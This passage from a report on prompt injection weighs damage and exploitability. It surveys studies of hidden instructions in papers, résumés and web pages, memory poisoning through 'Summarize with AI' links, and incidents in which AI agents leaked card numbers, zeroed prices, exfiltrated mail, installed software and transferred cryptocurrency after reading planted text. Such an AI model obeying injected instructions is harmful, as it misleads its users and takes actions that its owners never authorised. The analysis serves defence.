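The measured effects of such text range from almost nothing to complete control. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) found some of the largest in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*. They made four versions of one urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws, and had three small models review each version 30 times under each set of conditions. Hidden praise raised the average score from Gemini 2.0 Flash from 2.5 to 5 out of 5. Recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100% across the three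 models. The share of reviews that found all the planted flaws in the methods section fell from 56% to 26%, so an editor would see a better score and fewer of the reasons to doubt it.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) covers far more papers (1,441) and reports a much smaller effect. A hidden instruction raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21. *Publish to Perish* (2025) couldn't show in a two-paper pilot that the kind of instruction found in real preprints worked, because GPT-4o had reviewed both very favourably without it.

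Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used ten models to review 1,000 submissions to the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 94% of them a score on the accepting side with no injection, 100% with hidden praise and 0% with hidden criticism. Human reviewers had given such scores 43% of the time, so the model's rate was already about 50 percentage points higher than theirs before hidden praise added another six. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 54% with no injection to 100% with hidden praise. Three of the ten models hardly reacted to the injections, but all three also broke the review form's scoring rules in more than half their reviews, so their resistance may only reflect a general failure to follow instructions.

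*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 conference papers. To avoid the leniency problem, it looked only at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 before the injection. Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76% of these low-scoring papers and took 71% of them to 8 or higher. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 9.5% and 1.8%. The same hidden line could therefore decide the outcome or have no effect, depending on which model a reviewer uses, and an author doesn't usually know that.

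Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score for only about one low-scoring paper in ten, but 39% of the reviews contained fewer negative remarks than before. Some of that softening would probably happen in any second review. Still, milder criticism with an unchanged score is the sort of change an editor would overlook.

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, report that hidden text reversed 608 of 720 recommendations across 180 medical manuscripts and four models. The text always asked for the opposite of the model's first recommendation, and the models had accepted most manuscripts, so 643 of the attempts asked for rejection. An author tampering with their own paper would ask for acceptance, so the other 77 attempts are more relevant to that threat. Of those, 58 (about three quarters) succeeded, though the sample is much smaller.

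Whether any of this affects publication depends on how many reviewers have a model write their reviews. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites a finding that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. For ICLR 2026, the company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21% were fully AI-generated, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). If a paper gets four reviews and AI-written ones are distributed at random, the chance that at least one is AI-written is 1 − 0.79⁴, or about 61%, and the chance that three or more are is about 3%. So a hidden instruction would often reach one reviewer but seldom a majority. Moving one score in four from 5 to 8 raises the average by 0.75, which could change the decision on a borderline paper but would do little for a very weak one.

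Authors can also get a better rating without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes a method that rewords only a paper's abstract. Across 100 papers, the strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time and raised ratings from Gemini 3 Flash by 1.31. This isn't prompt injection, because there is no planted instruction, but the editor still receives an inflated rating, so removing every hidden instruction would prevent only part of the damage.

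### Job applications and product rankings

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. In the first tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience, and one résumé contained an extra line that added no qualifications. A line of simple praise moved that résumé up an average of 4.2 places under DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 under GPT-4o-mini. An outright instruction to prefer the candidate moved it up 4.1 and 2.4 places, respectively.

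They then mixed five candidates who had ten years of experience with five who had five years. A less experienced candidate who used the injected instruction gained 6.5 places under DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 under GPT-4o-mini. In the pools of equal candidates, the advantage shrank as more of them used it, and under DeepSeek-V3.2 it was close to zero once about 80% did.

Real applicants who hide text in their résumés mostly hide keywords rather than instructions to a model. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. More than 90% of these contained hidden skills or job experience with no instruction to the model. By their percentages, only about 140 résumés, or 7 in every 10,000, contained instructions. They count both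 kinds as prompt injection, but applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, presumably to fool ordinary keyword searches. They did not measure whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

Sellers have an obvious reason to use the same technique. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024) describes a product that a model didn't recommend at all until the researchers added text to the product's information page, which made it the top recommendation. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), a tablet computer went from usually ranking in the bottom half to consistently ranking first. These are striking individual examples from 2024, so they don't show how often a seller would succeed today. Researchers now have a common benchmark for this kind of manipulation, *GEO-Bench* (2026).

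Search summaries have the same weakness, because the model writes them from pages that anyone can publish. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes how the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed in March 2023 that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot generate false information.

### AI Recommendation Poisoning

Each of these manipulations affects only one ranking or review. Microsoft (2026) described a way to make the bias persist, which its security researchers call AI Recommendation Poisoning. It relies on the memory feature of modern assistants, which saves facts about a user and uses them in later conversations.

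A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The reader gets a summary, but the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves that as one of the reader's preferences, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

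Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts tried to put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that website owners can install like any other plugin. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

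Microsoft counted attempts, and doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference or what anyone bought as a result. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in its own assistant, Copilot. But the researchers looked only at links in email, so they would have missed buttons that readers found by browsing.

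Microsoft's examples of harm are plausible but hypothetical. In the main one, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog and, weeks later, asks an assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends a fictitious firm called Relecloud, and the company commits millions to it. Other scenarios involve a small business that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency and a parent who asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old.

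The attack is neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect injection, because the company writes the request but it arrives as the user's own message. An assistant's precautions against instructions in web pages may therefore not apply to it. The attack fits "tampering" better than the supplier's email does, because if it succeeds, it adds an entry to stored data without the user's knowledge. The user can delete that entry, and Microsoft advises people to open their assistant's memory settings and remove anything they don't recognise, but someone who suspects nothing is unlikely to look.

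### What determines the size of the damage

A rough estimate of the expected harm multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = n × p × a × c

Here *n* is the number of answers people receive that were generated with the planted text in the model's input, *p* is the chance that the text changes the answer, *a* is the chance that someone acts on the changed answer without noticing the problem, and *c* is the harm that action causes. The experiments in medicine, reviewing and hiring all measure *p*. An attack success rate of 94% is therefore an estimate of *p* alone, and *n*, *a* and *c* remain unknown.

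Suppose the supplier's sentence works half the time, the office manager follows the summary one time in five, and she then overpays by £300. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × £300, or £30. If the same sentence sits on a web page that 10,000 buyers' assistants read, the total expected loss is £300,000. The figures are invented, but they show why reach can matter more than the seriousness of any single mistake. Each buyer loses only £30 on average, so nobody has much reason to investigate.

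Duration affects *n*. A planted sentence in an email affects one morning's summary, but a preference stored in memory can affect every relevant question until the user deletes it. Checking affects *a*, and how much it does so depends on whether the checker has another source of information.

| Case | Stakes | Who could catch it | Who gets the altered output | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
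| Unsafe drug advice (Lee and colleagues) | A patient's health | A doctor or pharmacist, if the patient sees one | Each patient whose messages the attacker can change | Often several turns of one conversation |
| Hidden praise in a paper (Li and colleagues) | A publication | Other reviewers and the editor | Reviewers who give the file to a susceptible model | One round of review |
| Hidden line in a résumé (Baxi and colleagues) | A job interview | A recruiter who reads the résumés | Each employer the candidate applies to | One ranking |
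| Remembered preference (Microsoft) | Anything from a recipe to an investment | The user, in the memory settings | Each person who clicks and whose assistant saves it | Until someone deletes it |

In DREAD, stakes belong under damage, and the number of people belongs under affected users, one of the two factors that Tete left out. Duration has no separate factor, so raters have to remember to include it under damage. Two raters who agree on every fact about a remembered preference could still rate its damage differently if only one of them considers the weeks it lasts.

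### Does a bad answer harm only the people who trust it?

One could object that an altered answer does nothing by itself and misleads only a user who trusts it. People have always had to deal with biased salesmen and bad reference books. On this view, the damage should be low whenever a competent person evaluates the answer before making a decision.

This is partly right. Lee and colleagues had no clinician in their simulations, and a pharmacist would probably stop a thalidomide prescription for a pregnant woman. Sometimes the model's output also gives the reader a reason to be suspicious. In the first round of injections by Tomazini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 identified the hidden text in 19 of the 180 manuscripts and refused to review them. When the researchers changed the prompt to warn about embedded recommendations, it reported the text in almost 99% of manuscripts.

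But a model could warn the reader about the hidden text and still change its recommendation. DeepSeek-V3 reported the text in 61% of manuscripts and changed its recommendation in 99%. GPT-4 never reported it and changed its recommendation in 83%. A reviewer using GPT-4 would have had to judge the paper independently to notice anything wrong, and many people use a model to avoid that work.

The evidence on both sides is weakest on how much people trust such answers. Microsoft states that users don't always verify an assistant's recommendations as they might a stranger's advice, but it doesn't measure this. The medical experiments involved no patients making decisions, and Baxi and colleagues didn't model what recruiters do with a ranking. The tests show that planted text can change outputs, and the preprints, résumés and summary buttons show that people try it. None of them documents a patient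 who took the wrong drug or a company that signed the wrong contract. A "high" damage rating for a medical assistant is therefore based on the stakes and how easily the outputs change, not on recorded injuries.

The objection also leaves out people who never see the answer. In a strict ranking of ten candidates, if one résumé gains four places, the other nine lose four places between them. Those candidates' scepticism of AI doesn't protect them, because it is the recruiter who decides whether to trust the ranking. The recruiter may have hired someone adequate and have no reason to regret it.

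## What harm follows when the altered output controls tools or private data?

Suppose the office manager's company lets her email assistant reorder supplies as well as summarise her mail. The paper supplier sends the same message, with its planted request to treat the supplier's offer as the best of the week. The assistant may now buy the paper before she has read anything.

The model still only produces text. To make ordering possible, the developer adds a list of tools to the prompt, each with a name and a short description. One tool might search the mailbox and another might place an order. When the model's output contains a request for a tool in the agreed format, the code around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then produces its next output, which may request another tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*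 (Chu, 2026) includes this ability to change the environment in its definition of an agent.

The model has no account in the purchasing system, so the code logs in with the manager's or the company's permissions, and the system receives a valid order from an authorised buyer. The person who planted the text needs none of these permissions. A supplier's name that would only be a recommendation in a summary becomes a purchase in a tool request. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how text hidden in a Microsoft service for software teams can lead a coding agent to use the developer's access to reach sensitive data.

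An injection that starts as a failure of integrity can therefore cause other kinds of harm. If the assistant forwards a confidential contract, it discloses private information. If it pays a false invoice, the company loses money, and if it can run commands on a computer, the company may lose control of that computer. Chu points out that this kind of harm can come from combining actions that are each authorised. For example, the assistant may have permission to search old mail and to send email, but nobody meant it to send the search results to a supplier. A check that examines one action at a time would allow both the search and the email.

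### What the assistant may read, change and send

A planted sentence can only make an application read, change or send what its permissions already allow, so those permissions limit the damage. The three versions of the manager's assistant below all receive the same email.

| Version | May read | May change | May send | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | New messages | Nothing | Text to the manager's screen | She believes a slanted summary |
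| Search and reply | The whole mailbox and shared files | Nothing | Email to anyone | Confidential files reach a stranger |
| Purchasing | The whole mailbox and shared files | Orders and supplier records | Email to anyone, and payments | The company's money goes to the wrong party, up to the spending limit |

Disclosure requires both reading private data and sending it out. An assistant that can read every file but write only to the manager's screen cannot pass a file to the supplier, and one that can email anyone but read only the supplier's own message has no private data to send. Developers can easily overlook a way of sending data, because even fetching a web page sends a request to somebody else's server, and that request can carry data.

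The purchasing version also raises the expected loss, which the previous section put at £30 for a sentence that worked half the time. If the assistant places the order itself, nobody has to believe the summary first, so the chance that a successful injection leads to an order rises from one in five to certainty, and the expected loss rises to £150. If the planted sentence can also inflate the order to a spending limit of £5,000, and the company loses all of it, the expected loss is £2,500. The supplier does the same work in every case, so exploitability doesn't change.

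Security companies sometimes rate the same flaw differently for this reason. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a weakness that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser agent that can read a user's mail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated it high by default and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. The attack used a forged click instead of injected text, but the same reasoning applies to prompt injection.

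Wide access can also cause harm without an attacker. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an agent posted a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack, its internal chat service, after several agents had shared one cloud computer. Tighter permissions would have limited that accident as well.

### Card details and a free holiday

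*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, published by the security company Tenable in December 2025, demonstrates both data disclosure and loss of money. Tenable's researchers built an AI travel agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees make agents without writing code. The agent could create, look up and edit reservations, and the researchers gave it restrictive instructions about how to behave. They used invented customers and card numbers.

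The agent gave the researchers the card details of several other customers and cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. No customer was at risk. Tenable mentions no fix by Microsoft and directs its advice at companies that build such agents. Tenable also sells a product for securing these agents.

Tenable describes the price change as prompt injection, but the card leak needed only what it calls "a straightforward prompt". The team had expected the lookup tool to return a single reservation, but the agent ran it several times, and nothing checked whether the person asking owned the reservations. A web form with the same gap would have leaked the same cards, so a reviewer could reasonably record the leak as a missing access check instead of an injection.

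Stricter permissions would have stopped both. The lookup could have returned only the logged-in customer's reservations, and the editing tool could have covered dates and guest numbers but not prices. Tenable recommends such limits, down to individual fields, even if a company has to split its data stores to get them. The team had allowed the agent to edit reservations without realising that this included the price. An employee with no technical training could make the same mistake, since security researchers did.

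### Private data in Microsoft's Copilot

*CoSnitch* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Users can connect it to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and OneDrive to ask it questions about their mail and files. The researchers showed that one click on a link could make Copilot send information from those accounts to a server they controlled. The exposed data included the full text of emails, calendar entries, files and earlier conversations with Copilot.

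This was also a demonstration, and Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used the flaws in a real attack. Varonis reported them to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches more than seven months later, on 18 August 2026.

What a victim could lose depended on what they had connected to Copilot. A victim who had connected nothing could still lose their chat history and whatever Copilot had stored about them, and a connected work mailbox put years of correspondence at risk. Varonis advises companies to review each connection because "fewer connections mean a smaller blast radius".

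But a list of an application's connections can understate the damage. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. An attacker who obtained that password could log in to a system that Copilot had no access to. An estimate of the maximum damage must therefore include whatever the leaked information gives access to, and few people know how many passwords their old email contains.

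The researchers also used a web page to write an instruction into Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. Like the marketing preferences that Microsoft found companies planting, the entry persists, and changing a password doesn't remove it. In one example, they planted a note that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. A user who relied on Copilot's later answers might leave that vulnerability unpatched.

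Copilot's business version has had similar problems. In June 2026, The Next Web reported another Varonis finding, SearchLeak, in which one click could expose a worker's emails, calendar entries and indexed files. That December, Cato AI Labs published three more attacks under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to open it. Copilot leaked work data when the victim next made an ordinary request that retrieved the message. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic that should have prevented part of this, but it failed.

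Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covered ReLeak under a headline about a campaign to steal data from victims. However, Cato's researchers knew of no real attacks, and Microsoft had patched all three routes between 17 September and 15 November. The Copilot findings show that serious disclosure was repeatedly possible in a very widely used product, but they don't record a loss.

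### An unwanted program on developers' computers

The coding tool Cline was attacked in February 2026. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the attack to a bot that the company had set up in December 2025. The bot used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the bot could run commands on the computer that processed it.

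On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the program also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages.

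Cline found no sign that the attacker had taken user data or altered anything else, and describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that poses no security risk. That slightly understates the risk, because the account LWN quotes calls OpenClaw an agent "with full system access". Such an agent, running on a computer without the owner's knowledge, would itself be a target for prompt injection.

The bot's official permissions let it read Cline's code and write on reports, but not publish a release. However, it shared temporary storage with the process that built the nightly releases, and that process had the publishing credentials. A threat model based on the bot's permission settings would have greatly underestimated the possible harm. Cline concluded that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

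A security researcher, Adnan Khan, had reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the bot within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the attack on a copy of the project, not on Cline's own.

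Accounts differ on when the attacker got in. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. But *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the credential theft to 27 January, almost two weeks before the disclosure. If that is right, a quick response to Khan's first report would have prevented the attack. The same analysis finds the evidence more consistent with a research demonstration than a malicious campaign, although the people who received OpenClaw had not consented.

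Cline calls the actual impact low but says it is treating the exposure of its publishing credentials seriously. The same access could have delivered malware to every one of those computers. When answering DREAD's damage question, a rater must choose whether to score what this attacker did or what the next one might do. Most security teams would score the second, which makes the damage high. Cline has since removed the bot, stopped using long-lived publishing credentials for this program and limited any future automation of this kind to read-only access.

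Forever Security reported another case that autumn, on 22 October 2026. A file planted in a customer's Downloads folder contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company said it stopped the agent before any code ran. The company couldn't determine how the file got there. The file was on a customer's machine, so this was more than a laboratory test, but nobody has shown who planted it or whom they were targeting.

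### A wallet that obeyed a chatbot's account

On 4 May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) estimates the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000.

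The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose trading bot carries out transactions. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely. The attacker sent Grok a message on X, which Grok and Bankr's bot turned into a transfer of 3 billion tokens. According to AMBCrypto, the underlying blockchain software had no flaw, and the attacker had reportedly widened the wallet's permissions first.

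This is the clearest theft among these cases. Grok is built to reply to strangers in public, so once its account could also move money, a stranger's message could lead to a payment without a person approving it. Giskard's *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026) classifies the incident as both prompt injection and "excessive agency", meaning that the application could do more than it should. Both are entries in a list of risks published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. A limit on transfers would have reduced the loss even if Grok had produced the same reply.

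About 80% of the funds later went back to Bankr, and the remaining 20%, worth around $30,000, was in dispute. That recovery is weak evidence of how much damage a future attack would do, because the transfer had already gone through and a different thief might have kept the money.

### The Instagram accounts

In 2026 attackers used Meta's AI-assisted support tool to take over Instagram accounts, a much larger incident that may not have been prompt injection. Meta's filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, starting on 17 April, and gives 31 May as the date of discovery. The attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior leader of the US Space Force (Krebs on Security, 2026). SecurityWeek adds that criminals reportedly sold some of the stolen accounts.

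The total may be too high because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' rightful owners. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts the attackers had probably entered. Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links and made affected users choose new passwords, according to The Decoder.

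Krebs on Security described people tricking a bot into resetting passwords, which sounds like direct injection. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, mentions only a vulnerability in an AI-assisted recovery system. According to CyberInsider, Meta says the recovery tool worked as intended and the bug was in separate code. If so, the model may have followed its instructions correctly while other software failed to check that an email address belonged to the account's owner.

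The evidence for a "high" damage rating depends heavily on whether the Instagram case counts as prompt injection. If it does, prompt injection has harmed thousands of identifiable people. Otherwise, the real losses described here are one theft, most of which the victim recovered, and some unwanted software. For people who lost accounts, the harm is the same either way. The tool could hand over access to an account, and a reliable check outside the model would have prevented this whether the attacker had fooled the model or found a bug.

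### Agents that users connect to their own accounts

A company that builds an agent can at least ask its security staff what the agent should be able to do, but the user of a personal agent decides this by choosing which accounts to connect. Someone who connects a mailbox and a payment card lets the agent read, change and send data.

Those connections let a planted sentence do more harm if it works, because the agent can access both a person's correspondence and their money, but they don't make the sentence more likely to work. If many people connect agents this way, the same sentence can also reach more people whose correspondence and money are exposed.

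Planted text can also come from a legitimate company. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending prompts that asked AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The prompts were an anti-abuse measure, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). An agent could therefore have received such a request while using a large company's ordinary service. The local data it could have handed over would have depended on which files its owner had let it read.

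Varonis advises users to connect only the services they actively use. A shopping agent, for example, might get a payment card with a low limit but no access to the user's main mailbox. The agent could not then find last year's receipt or reply to a seller, so many people will connect the mailbox anyway.

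## Why is prompt injection rated easy to exploit, and do tests bear that out?

The paper supplier's attack requires an email account, the company's address and one extra sentence, which intuitively supports a high exploitability rating. Tete's stated reason for the rating, "Common attack vector", describes how common the attack is rather than how easy it is. Published tests mostly measure how often the attack works once the planted text is in the model's input.

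### Why the attack looks easy

On the scale of Meier and colleagues, a threat is highly exploitable if a novice programmer could carry it out, and prompt injection doesn't require any programming. An attacker only has to write a sentence in ordinary language, whereas attacking a database takes some knowledge of SQL. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what the browser's agent did. In the hiring experiments of Baxi and colleagues, a line of simple praise moved a résumé up about four places under one model.

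The supplier doesn't need an account on the target either, because anyone can write to the manager. Direct injection is a little harder because the attacker must be able to use the application, but for a public chatbot that may only require a free account. Some attacks require much more, such as control over a patient's messages, which Lee and colleagues assumed in their medical tests.

Attackers can often put their text where the application will read it. Fortune lists websites, documents and emails as hiding places. An email goes straight to the victim, but a planted web page works only if an agent visits it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to test its own models. Each training scenario assumes the attacker has this access and specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email body, a banner on a web page or part of a local file. If an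 agent opens a planted page in only one task out of a thousand, the attacker's chance of success per task is a thousandth of the rate measured in such a test.

Attackers can also retry easily. If the supplier's sentence fails, the manager gets an accurate summary and probably notices nothing, and the supplier can try a new wording next week. Attackers can also practise in private. OpenAI tested its automated attacker on Vendy, an AI agent by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker first practised on a simulation that closely matched the real machine, then used what had worked there. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider would rarely have such a good simulation, but anyone who can buy the same assistant as the target can practise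 on their own copy.

Prompt injection can be risky for the attacker even when it takes little effort. The supplier is identifiable, and a manager who finds one planted sentence may buy her paper elsewhere. An anonymous attacker with a disposable email address risks much less.

Finally, prompt injection has no general patch. When a company fixes an ordinary flaw, the attack stops working on every updated copy of the program, but David C of the NCSC thinks developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. Brave, itself a browser maker, has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks, according to Fortune.

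Individual attacks do stop working. An early version of OpenAI's attacker found a class of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. Because there is no general patch, somebody can probably still find a wording that works, but not necessarily every attacker can, and an old example copied from the internet may no longer work.

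### Is it a common attack?

Planting instructions in a résumé is among the easiest attacks, yet Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found hidden instructions in only about 7 of every 10,000 résumés they searched. Most people have no reason to attack anything, but a difficult attack can still be common if the reward is large enough.

Academic researchers study prompt injection heavily, but that is weak evidence of how often attackers use it. Chu surveyed 116 papers on the security of AI agents and found that the literature concentrated on jailbreaking and prompt injection. With a few exceptions, the survey left out vendors' advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences, where much of the evidence about real attacks appears.

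Statistics in the press can count attacks other than prompt injection. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) cites an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks" over a year, next to the case of an AI agent that broke into more than 600 firewalls. In attacks like that, the attacker uses AI as a tool, so a rise in them wouldn't show that more people are planting instructions for other people's assistants. Chu's survey has a similar problem. Its list of real-world confirmations includes an espionage campaign that attackers ran with AI and a browser extension vulnerability that may or may not have had victims.

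The open web provides more direct evidence. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. Such tools make injection easier to exploit because a buyer doesn't need to know which wording works. Phishing became easier in the same way once criminals began selling ready-made kits.

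These reports, the marketing prompts that Microsoft traced to 31 companies, and the theft from the wallet linked to Grok show that people use prompt injection for gain, but not how common it is. Finding a page with instructions for agents to send money doesn't show that any agent paid, and calculating a frequency would require knowing how many of the pages agents read contain no planted text.

### Why the same email can work on Tuesday and fail on Wednesday

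Suppose the supplier sends the same email on two mornings, and the summary calls the offer the best of the week on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. Applications commonly choose each token by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates, so a different draw early in the summary can change everything that follows. The rest of the prompt is also different, because other messages arrived overnight. The company that runs the model may also have updated it.

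Prompt injection is often less predictable than an attack on a conventional flaw. An attack that depends on a mistake in version 4 of a program tends to work on most copies of that version and on no copy of version 5. Prompt injection can give mixed results even when the model and the attack stay the same. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended thalidomide in four of the five attacked runs by Lee and colleagues.

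In DREAD, how reliably an attack works falls under reproducibility rather than exploitability. How much low reproducibility protects the victim depends on what the attacker wants. The supplier would like a favourable summary every week, so an injected sentence that usually fails is of limited use. A thief looking for one password needs to succeed only once and can repeat an unreliable attack until it works.

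Randomness also makes it hard to show that an application is safe. A developer who tries a planted sentence once and sees it fail has learned very little. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p reaches about 3%. So after 100 straight failures, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

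An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what it counts. Testers can report the share of single attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. For the same attacks, the second number is never lower than the first and is usually much higher.

### Competitions and attackers that adapt

Many of the attacks that researchers use in tests come from public competitions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs a series of them called the Arena, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the total at 19 challenges and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses, and not all of these conversations concern prompt injection.)

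Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with 1,810 attacks from that year's competitions. The attacks were placed in content that an agent would read while writing code, operating a computer or calling other tools, and they aimed at harms such as data theft, destruction of data and unauthorised payments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier.

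Gray Swan selected these attacks from a competition, so they are probably better than anything the paper supplier would write. But they are fixed, and a competitor or a determined criminal can look at what the model did and write new ones.

OpenAI's adaptive automated attacker sends an attack, observes the response and revises the attack. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It rewarded the attacker for each valid success and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their original task. To compare the attacker with people, OpenAI rebuilt a set of test scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues had published in 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The automated attacker found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

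These two figures complicate the idea that ordinary language is enough. People trying hard to attack GPT-5.1 failed in most of the scenarios, so writing a sentence that works takes some skill or a lot of patience. But the model wasn't secure in those scenarios either, since software attacked it successfully in most of them. In a smaller test, OpenAI's attacker tried to steal data from a coding agent in 10 scenarios. It succeeded in more of them than an ordinary GPT-5.5 model prompted to attack, and it used fewer tokens. OpenAI has not released the attacker to the public, but a rater who thinks criminals will soon have something similar should rate exploitability higher than one who is thinking only of the paper supplier.

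Results from adaptive tests are harder to compare, because two models may face different attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026), a study of 14 models, pairs adaptive attacks with a method that isolates single variables. Without such a control, a difference between two models' results may come from the attacks, the tools or the task.

### How often current models fail

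OpenAI's own tests mostly report average success rates for single attempts. For GPT-5.6, the company reported in August 2026 that its automated attacker's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the flagship, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three. The most capable model was therefore slightly easier to attack than the other two. Direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time against Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) warns against treating these percentages as the probability of a breach in a working product.

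OpenAI had also used its attacker's injections to train GPT-5.6, so the same attacker's low success rate is partly a result of that training. The tests used environments that the attacker hadn't trained on, which makes the result stronger evidence, but a different attacker could use methods that weren't in the model's training.

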